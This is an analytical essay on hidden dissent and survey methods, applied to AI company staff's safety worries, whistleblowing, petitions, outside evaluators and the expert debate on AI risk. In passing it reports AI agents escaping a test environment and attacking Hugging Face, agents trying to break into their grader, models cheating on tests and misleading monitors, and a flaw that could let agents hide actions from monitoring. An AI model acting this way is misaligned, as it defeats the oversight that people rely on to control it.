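Anonymity lets directors raise doubts they are afraid to voice openly. Westphal suggested to the Stanford Social Innovation Review that directors write down the pros and cons of a strategy without their names, and that someone then read them out. Reading them out also lets other doubters know they are not alone. The magazine describes a Denver public health group whose board spent months in meetings about running an illegal needle exchange. Mary Seawell, the vice president, thought she was the only one with misgivings. When she finally spoke, several others quickly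 agreed. An anonymous vote in the first month could have revealed their shared doubts.

Telling people about pluralistic ignorance may help too. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* describes a 1998 experiment in which Schroeder and Prentice told some new college students, in group discussions, that they might be overestimating how comfortable their peers were with drinking. Those students later reported drinking significantly less than students whose discussions had been about decision-making. They may not have reported their drinking accurately, and a student at a party has less to lose than an employee, but the result suggests that the mistake can be corrected.

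Some people stay silent even in anonymous surveys. Suppose 60 of 100 staff reply and 12 of them disagree with the plan. That is 20% of those who replied, but the figure for the whole staff could be anywhere from 12% to 52%, depending on what the other 40 think. If they didn't reply because they distrusted the promise of anonymity, it is probably above 20%. In a small team, the manager may also be able to tell who wrote a comment from its style.

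Liu and colleagues recommend that everybody in a meeting see the questions and the results, and that nobody use them in performance reviews. Employees have little reason to be honest in a survey whose results only the boss will see.

When people don't trust that a survey is anonymous, a list experiment lets them answer without revealing their view even to the researcher. The researcher divides staff at random into two groups. One group sees, say, four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work". The other sees the same four and a sensitive one, such as "The company should cancel the launch". People report how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. Since the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their averages estimates the share who hold the sensitive view. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, the estimate is 0.3, or 30%.

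This protection makes the estimate much less precise, because the harmless statements add noise. Suppose each group has 100 people and the answers have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference is

√(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.14

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 30%, from about 2% to 58%. The leader has learned that somebody probably wants to cancel the launch, but can't tell whether it is a handful of people or most of the staff. If all 200 people had answered a direct question honestly, the interval would have been 24% to 36%. A list experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to match that precision, which rules it out for most companies.

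But a precise estimate can still be wrong if people lie. If only half of those who hold the view admit it, the direct question gives 15%, with an interval of about 10% to 20%, which excludes the true figure of 30%. Whether to ask directly or use a list experiment therefore depends on how much people are hiding. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor (2020) reviewed thirty years of list experiments and found that direct questions were typically off by less than 10 percentage points. Most of those experiments surveyed the public rather than employees answering their employer.

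The method doesn't protect someone who agrees with all five statements, because answering "five" reveals agreement with the sensitive one. So the harmless statements should include some that few people accept. The sensitive statement may also change how people answer the others. For a staff of a few hundred, it is usually better to ask directly and have an outsider collect the answers, as long as employees believe the outsider won't pass on their names.

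## What AI company staff say about risk, and what holds them back

Some people who build advanced AI systems think those systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Measuring how common this view is would require a private survey of a random sample of staff at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The available evidence is mostly contracts, open letters, resignations and conversations with reporters, so it mainly reflects people who feel strongly.

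Staff can also hide a view from the public without hiding it from their bosses. If a researcher argues with the chief executive every week but never posts about it, a senator may misjudge what the company's staff think, but the chief executive knows her view.

### Agreements not to criticise

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed, so outsiders had no way of knowing why former employees so rarely complained.

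Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and apparently gave up a large stake, according to News Anyway's *Meet the AI Whistleblowers Risking Everything to Expose Big Tech's Blind Spots* (2026). After the Vox report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. The company released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take back anyone's vested equity.

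Concern about safety inside the companies was already on record by then. In March 2024 Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, described a report for the US government whose co-author had found serious worries among workers at leading laboratories. That June, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to:

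- stop forbidding criticism about risks, and stop using vested equity to punish it;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
- refrain from punishing people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatures support the complaint. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former ones gave their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. These are small numbers, but the current OpenAI employees evidently thought signing by name was risky. TIME reported that OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

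Similar contract terms remained in use elsewhere. In October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned from Google DeepMind in London over Google's military work, told the BBC that she was in principle forbidden for life from criticising Google. On the same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just left, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Kirsch challenged the clause through a formal disclosure in September, and that he said nothing had changed.

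Dozens of current staff then discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform. A Google executive told them on 30 October that the company would not enforce it against people who leave, and a spokesperson later said new contracts no longer restrict criticism after employment ends. Existing contracts did not change. An employee quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* wanted the freedom to speak because the public often has no other way to learn about harms from AI.

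The clause may explain less of the earlier silence than its wording suggests. Some current employees found it only when Liguori's interview led them to check their contracts, so it couldn't have deterred them before then. Kirsch did know about it, and in September, while he still worked at Google DeepMind, he wrote publicly that he worried AI would kill everyone. But a warning about AI in general doesn't necessarily criticise Google, and the clause would have mattered more to someone who wanted to say that Google was being careless.

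### What the law protects

British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. A protected disclosure must be in the public interest and tend to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, such as a crime or a threat to health and safety. One Google employee doubted that the lifetime ban was enforceable but thought it would intimidate people anyway. That is plausible, because a worker may have to pay a lawyer to find out whether the law applies.

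*A Right to Warn* objected that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, when many of the risks its signatories feared weren't yet regulated. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, addresses part of this objection. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

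SB 53 doesn't protect most of what staff have done in public. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, not when they post on social media. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Evidence that a particular model can help make a biological weapon may meet that test, but a belief that the whole industry is moving too fast probably won't.

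A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend protection across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and News Anyway still described it as proposed a year later.

### From petition to resignation

Large numbers of AI company staff were dissenting well before the resignation that made their worries famous. In March 2026, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In July, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development, according to Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. Clubic's November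 article *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* puts the number of signatories at more than 1,200.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher in his twenties, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 100 million views. One colleague then wrote in an internal group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," according to a New York Times article carried by the Irish Times. Another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public" and called it a good thing.

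These messages are good evidence that some Anthropic employees had privately expressed similar views before Coxon did so publicly, but weaker evidence of how many had. People share group chats with colleagues they like and trust, so the false consensus effect is likely to be strong there.

Coxon made a broader claim, that "the people building AI" earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. KNBA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports more cautiously that many, but not all, AI researchers share his concerns or some version of them. RAI's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the concerns that nearly 4,000 researchers gave in a survey. Most were preoccupied with everyday problems in how people use AI. Malicious use, for example, came up in 10.6% of answers. These researchers weren't a sample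 of AI company staff, and someone who named fraud as a concern may also consider extinction a serious risk. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that Coxon speaks for the whole profession.

The executives can hardly have mistaken their staff's public silence for agreement that everything was fine, because Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had both written about the dangers. At an employee meeting the week Coxon resigned, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace on 12 September, and Altman quickly agreed. Outsiders seem to have been more surprised. Representative Ro Khanna called the episode "a wake-up call to the Congress".

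Connor Leahy, whose organisation ControlAI lobbies for regulation, told the New York Times that people had kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist or extreme. The employees whom Milliken and her colleagues interviewed similarly feared looking like troublemakers. After Coxon spoke, Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, Julie Steele at OpenAI and Kirsch all went public with their worries while still employed. Coxon may have helped them by showing that disagreement was possible, as the one honest partner did for Asch's participants.

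But some people had also changed their minds. Coxon said that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had increased his concern, and that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until something snapped. Some of the dissent was new, so its sudden rise overstates how much disagreement staff had been hiding in, say, January.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three researchers, named in news reports as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, and the case involved their work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. All three had recently posted about AI safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes Balesni as saying on 10 September that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. A day later Korbak wrote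 that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

The researchers responded with an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, warning that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders replied that the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They said their investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, according to the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

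OpenAI's denial is weak evidence, because the company would have issued one whether or not it was true. The timing is also weak evidence, because several other employees had criticised the company publicly without any report that it fired them. Safety researchers who work closely with outside evaluators also have more chances than most people to break rules about sharing information. Korbak's post is evidence in OpenAI's favour for the period before the dismissals, since he thought the company tolerated his criticism.

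The dismissals can frighten staff even if OpenAI is telling the truth, because other employees can't see the investigation, only that three outspoken people have lost their jobs. In Morrison and Milliken's account of organisational silence, staff conclude that speaking up is risky when a critic misses a promotion, and a dismissal is harder to ignore. An employee who accepts OpenAI's explanation may also become more careful about talking to outside evaluators, since that is where the three got into trouble.

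Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that a fourth OpenAI safety employee, David Robinson, had resigned in late September and written in *The Atlantic* that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. Four departures are too few to change the balance of opinion at OpenAI, but they may reduce the dissent its leaders hear, as in the earlier example of departing objectors.

### Researchers and executives

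On 24 November Axios reported on disputes inside Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, employees were debating whether the companies should keep their strongest models for internal use, and whether to continue training new ones at all. One worry was that models trained with rewards for passing tests learn to cheat on them. Another was that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning and give their human monitors misleading explanations.

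The dispute only partly follows the split between researchers and executives that Mint describes. Inc. Russia reports that some of Axios's sources thought the leaders were underestimating the risk. But insiders also disagreed with each other, as some told Axios that the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Some of the strongest warnings have come from senior leaders, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who has said that nobody is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. Spokespeople for both companies told Axios that safety could slow their releases.

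Two dozen sources are enough to establish that a dispute exists, especially as neither company denied it, but they can't show how large it is. Reporters look for people with something to tell, and contented engineers have little reason to talk to them. Inc. Russia notes that outsiders also can't check what the sources say about unreleased models.

### Who signs, and who doesn't

More than 1,200 people have signed a petition to slow down their own industry. That is a lot, but it is hard to say what share of the staff they represent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites the film *The AI Doc*, according to which more than 20,000 people work on human-level AI and fewer than 200 of them focus on safety. If those figures are roughly right, the signatories amount to about 6% of the total, and at least 1,000 of them are not safety specialists.

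The 6% who signed the petition don't show what the other 94% of staff think. The share would be 6% if 8% of staff wanted a slowdown and three-quarters of them signed, but also if 40% wanted one and only 15% of them signed. People may leave a petition unsigned because they disagree with it, but also because they never saw it, disliked a sentence in it, or feared their manager's reaction.

People may also sign something they don't quite believe. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, and within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, was a director who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier.

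Many of the people who signed the letter no doubt thought the board had made a terrible mistake. But employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale at risk. He also seemed likely to return, which would make him the boss of anyone who hadn't signed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, later said staff had been afraid to go against him, though she had an obvious interest in that explanation. Once nine in ten people have signed a letter, a missing name stands out, so the last hundred signatures are probably weaker evidence of private opinion than the first hundred.

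In July 2026, by contrast, employees had a financial reason not to sign, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public and a slowdown could reduce the value of their equity. So few people signed that nobody would have noticed a missing name. Each signature is therefore better evidence of sincere belief than one from 2023. Some signers may still have felt social pressure from friends who worry about AI. After Coxon's resignation, some employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

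Even people who signed the July petition sincerely didn't necessarily disagree with the company's leaders. The signatories wanted a mechanism for slowing the industry's pace, and by mid-September Altman and Amodei had both endorsed a coordinated slowdown. An employee who wants the company to stop training even if its rivals continue disagrees with them much more sharply, but a signature on the petition doesn't show whether someone holds that view.

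### The 82% survey

In October 2026 a marketing agency called Movchan published a survey that seemed to measure silence directly. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the AI workers surveyed had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity.

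The figure doesn't show that 82% of the staff at OpenAI or Anthropic are hiding fears about safety. The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so an employee who didn't mention that a chatbot gets dates wrong would count. "AI workers" may include people at any company that makes or uses AI. An outside agency can't draw a random sample of the leading laboratories' employees because it has no list of them, so its respondents were presumably volunteers or members of a commercial survey panel. People who have had a bad experience may be more willing to answer questions about it.

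The share is also unremarkable, since it is close to the 85% in Milliken's interviews with people in ordinary jobs. Both figures include anyone who kept quiet even once, so they can be high even if silence is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that every worker has had 16 concerns over the years, and each time had a 90% chance of raising it. The chance of having raised all 16 is

0.9^16 ≈ 0.19

So even though these workers would have voiced nine out of ten concerns, 81% of them would have kept quiet at least once, and 49% more than once. These figures are close to what Movchan found.

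The answers about motives are more useful. Respondents mentioned fear of losing equity nearly as often as fear of blacklisting, which supports the complaint in *A Right to Warn* that unpaid or revocable equity gives companies leverage over their staff. The same question would be worth asking of a proper sample.

Movchan also found that 72% of respondents would support a pause on AI capability, about twelve times the share of AI workers who seem to have signed the July petition. Perhaps anonymity let people say what they were afraid to sign, or perhaps the survey reached an unusual group. This survey can't show which explanation is right, but a survey of randomly chosen staff could.

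### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them and report on incidents and safety practices. Anthropic promised to give such evaluators about the same access that employees have, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who can talk freely to staff might hear things that executives don't.

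OpenAI had already tried a limited version of this from 21 July to 11 August, when it admitted one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI's people accompanied them on site. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received.

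Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, drew criticism because it already had a joint business with Anthropic. Other evaluators wrote in an open letter that nobody should assess a company while doing other significant business with it. Anthropic then gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is so far the only organisation in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access.

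OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The agreements are for short pilots on agreed subjects, and none involves checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The evaluators can't read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he had asked colleagues why they were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more.

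| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | One from each | Six | Six |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI limits whom they can talk to |
| Publication | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | No company veto; Anthropic can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, and METR may discuss the removals | Two reports, which OpenAI can ask to redact for confidentiality but not because a finding is unfavourable |

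OpenAI has a legitimate reason to be careful, because evaluators who work in several companies could carry trade secrets between them, and a stolen model could do harm. But one of Apollo's terms is badly suited to hearing from worried staff. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a failed test. To publish this, Apollo may have to ask OpenAI to confirm it, and if only four people knew about the test, the manager can guess who talked. Apollo is at least allowed to say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

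METR's six researchers at Anthropic are in a better position than a reporter. They work in the building, staff have permission to talk to them, and the company can't block their conclusions. A nervous employee may still hesitate to message them on Anthropic's own systems. The researchers will also hear mostly from people who come to them, so their sample may be one-sided in the same way as a reporter's.

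The evaluators' main task is to examine models, safeguards and safety practices. To learn what staff think, they would have to survey employees systematically. They could, for instance, pick 100 employees at random, ask each the same few questions in private, and publish only the totals. If 30% favoured a pause and nearly everyone answered, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. The questions should separate slowing down together with rivals from slowing down alone, because Altman and Amodei have already endorsed slowing down together.

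## The charge of bias in the AI risk debate

The leaders of the AI industry disagree about extinction risk at least as sharply as their staff do, and each side attributes the other's view to its interests. People who dismiss the risk call the warnings marketing or an attempt at regulatory capture, which means getting rules that suit the biggest companies. They also say the fear comes from a closed community whose members mostly listen to one another. People who warn of the risk reply that those who dismiss it profit from rapid development and run firms where few employees contradict the boss. Both sides also make arguments about AI itself, which could be right whatever their motives.

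### Those who dismiss the risk

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run most advanced AI systems. In September 2026 he said there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. He was answering Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, so the figure doesn't cover 2040 or 2100.

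Huang also questioned the motives of people who warn about AI risk. Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, quotes him as saying that he didn't know what those reasons were, but that AI companies were really asking for relief from existing laws. He has a point about the laws, because rivals who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September accuses the leading AI companies of doing so.

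Huang argues that AI's dangers are engineering problems, and his position is more demanding than "0%" suggests. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that he saw two such problems in the Hugging Face attack. One was containment, since the testers hadn't isolated the agents properly. The other was alignment, which he described as telling software which ways of reaching its goal are off limits. He said that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification, while most AI labs put 80% into capability, and he expects the labs to reverse that. He also supported outside safety auditors and said that labs should shut down if they can't contain their experiments.

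The weak point is the comparison with chips. A faulty chip doesn't look for a way around its tests, but OpenAI's agents tried to break into the system that graded them. If training can produce goals that nobody specified, a list of forbidden methods may not be enough.

Nvidia is worth $5.3 trillion because of demand for AI chips, and a slowdown could reduce that demand. When CBS asked why Americans should trust him, Huang replied that unsafe products would make Nvidia less valuable. That gives him a reason to prevent accidents that customers would soon notice, but a weaker one to worry about a disaster that may be decades away. Nothing reliable is known about what Nvidia's staff think of extinction risk. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* links to an interview in which Huang said he criticises everything his more than 42,000 employees show him, but that doesn't show what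 they tell him.

Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and runs Meta, published the essay *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. He is surprised that so many AI developers talk of doom, and can't understand why anyone who believed it would rush to build the technology. He thinks the greater danger is that a few institutions, or a single AI system, will control superintelligence. He argues that no system can be aligned with everyone, because people's values conflict, so it is safer to give everybody an agent that serves their own goals. The agents would then check one another, as competing interests do in a democracy.

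Zuckerberg accepts that an AI system able to improve itself could become more powerful than all the others combined while using only a fraction of the world's computers. To reduce this risk, he proposes that several labs reach self-improving AI at about the same time and that most computing power go to people's own goals. He disagrees with Amodei about the remedy at least as much as about the danger.

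His argument relies heavily on the claim that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, the companies must have solved alignment. Users can tell whether an agent ordered the right groceries, but not how it would behave with much more power. They may also prefer an agent that serves them badly, like the people who gave flattering chatbots higher ratings.

The proposals in Zuckerberg's essay would suit Meta, which trails OpenAI and Anthropic. He opposes delaying American models by even a month, and wants fewer restrictions on training data for open models. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, point out that he published the essay days after a Meta model hacked another company. PPC Land notes that he never mentions advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. But not all of his interests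 favour these proposals. Griffin and Wagner, in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, report that Meta had spent about a year shifting towards models it could keep private and charge for.

Zuckerberg controls Meta, and he says that no one, including him, should decide alone how to release superintelligence. Meta's independent directors will therefore approve its safety criteria. This may help, though a board can find it hard to oppose a founder. Little is known about what Meta's staff think of extinction risk.

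Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2023 that the chance of an AI catastrophe was below 1%. He argues that language models don't understand the physical world or plan well enough to become a general intelligence, and that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He thinks engineers can build safety into future systems as they develop them, as they did with jet engines. Also in 2023, he accused Amodei and other AI executives of seeking regulatory capture. He now leads a company built on a rival approach to AI, so he too gains if people lose faith in language models. His staff's views on extinction aren't publicly known.

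LeCun's first argument, even if correct, only shows that language models won't be the dangerous systems. The second is more important, because people who warn about AI risk expect instrumental convergence, meaning that staying switched on and gathering resources would be useful for systems with very different goals. They don't usually claim that AI will want power for its own sake.

### Those who warn

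Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10% to 20%. He argues that humans have never dealt with anything more intelligent than themselves, so nobody knows how to keep control of it or can rule out disaster. According to Scribner (2026) in *Enough predictions*, Huang replied that the estimate isn't based on research, but Hinton himself had called such numbers a "wild guess". So both agree that the figure isn't scientific, but Huang concludes that Hinton shouldn't state it, while Hinton thinks that ignorance about something so dangerous is itself a reason to worry.

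Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely. He has less obvious reason than a chief executive to promote an AI company, although his warnings have brought him much attention. He also has no company staff who might be deferring to him.

Dario Amodei's commercial interest is much larger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and this development could outpace people's ability to understand them. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted as a devoted collective, pursuing targets nobody had assigned. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

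That prediction is specific enough to check, unlike most claims about extinction. But taking over computers falls far short of killing everyone. Amodei says the damage would grow as AI became more capable, but that requires further steps, which Huang would expect better containment to prevent.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that Amodei should help set the pace. Anthropic is winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. An opinion article in Financial Express reports a similar complaint from venture capitalists, who say that market leaders want a slowdown to keep their lead. Quartz read an earlier Amodei essay as partly a "positioning statement" by a company with trillions of dollars at stake.

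In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That is his own account, and it doesn't show how much Anthropic gained in reputation. He also proposes laws that would require audits and limit how fast AI can improve itself. These would constrain Anthropic but might burden a smaller rival more. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes readings of the first essay that range from a marketing ploy to a proposal far too weak for the danger.

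Zuckerberg finds it puzzling that people build what they fear. Amodei's answer is that others would build it anyway, so a careful company can improve the outcome. This is consistent, but someone who simply wanted to build AI could say the same. Umoh points out that the limits Amodei proposed in September depended on the whole industry, not on Anthropic acting alone.

Some of Anthropic's staff share his worries, and others, such as Coxon before he left, have gone further, so the company probably did not invent the fear to sell shares. It is less clear how many of them reached it independently. If most took the argument from the same few essays and friends, their warnings are weaker evidence than the same number of independent warnings would be, just as silence is weaker evidence of agreement when managers share a reason to keep quiet. The same applies to investors who picked up from one another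 the view that the fear is nonsense.

### What surveys of experts show

Both sides claim the support of experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with postgraduate training or professional experience in AI. P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these averages:

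| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, thought the risks were overstated and wanted general AI sooner. People in the other expected AI to become an agent that resists control. The groups disagreed sharply about whether we could turn AI off but little about whether it would try to preserve itself, so some people seem to expect AI to resist being turned off but think we will succeed anyway.

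Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that people overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Someone who quotes only one figure can make the field sound alarmed or relaxed, depending on which one they choose.

Many of the experts knew little about the arguments for concern. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of the experts familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

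Disbelief could also explain the unfamiliarity, because people who find the danger implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Field also gave participants one of four short articles, three of them warnings about technology and one a news story that didn't mention extinction. None had a clear effect on their beliefs, though five minutes of reading is a weak test. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey, so their answers may reflect one community's views.

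The research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey on the future of AI in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51%, also depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet about two-thirds thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Many researchers are therefore both hopeful and worried, and don't fit easily into either camp.

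The largest recent study of many kinds of AI harm is a Delphi study, which asks experts for their judgments over several rounds to find where they agree. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts assessed 24 risks. For 18 of them, the average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if organisations carried on as usual. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, adds that the estimates for five risks stayed at 10% or more even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

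These are estimates of catastrophe rather than extinction. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of privacy. Even with precautions, the estimate for environmental harm was 12%, the same as for dangerous AI capabilities. The risks overlap heavily, so no one can add the estimates up. If they were independent, eighteen chances of 10% would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham that they weren't saying these things would definitely happen.

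### Who didn't answer

None of the three surveys shows that everyone in the field agrees, or even what the average expert thinks. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Of those who replied, 77% endorsed the statement. The share among everyone emailed would be about 8% if all the people who didn't reply disagreed, and about 98% if they all agreed. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. If 40% of them gave a 10% chance or more to an outcome as bad as extinction, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 6% to 91%.

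Those limits are extreme, because non-respondents surely don't all think alike. If worried researchers were twice as likely as others to answer, the 40% among respondents would correspond to 25% of everyone contacted. If they were half as likely to answer, it would correspond to 57%. In both cases, worried researchers would be more than a fringe but not "everyone".

The direction of the error is hard to guess. People who fear extinction may be keener to fill in a survey about it, as Field acknowledges, but some may be too busy or may distrust the researchers. The AI Impacts questions covered many topics besides risk, so fear probably had less influence on who took part. The Delphi panel's members weren't randomly sampled, and someone who thinks AI risk is mostly hype would have little reason to answer several rounds of questions about 24 kinds of it. The panel is useful for comparing the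 risks with one another, but it can't show how many experts take them seriously.

### Eleven worried experts and eleven sceptics

If each side is biased because it hasn't properly considered the other's evidence, their views should move closer once they do. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tested this in 2023 and published the results the next year as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were AI experts worried about extinction. The other eleven were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments).

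Over eight weeks the participants read each other's arguments, debated them and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. Most spent dozens of hours on this. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

Ignorance of the other side's case is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, especially since both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of it either. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator concluding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about one percentage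 point of a gap of roughly 20.

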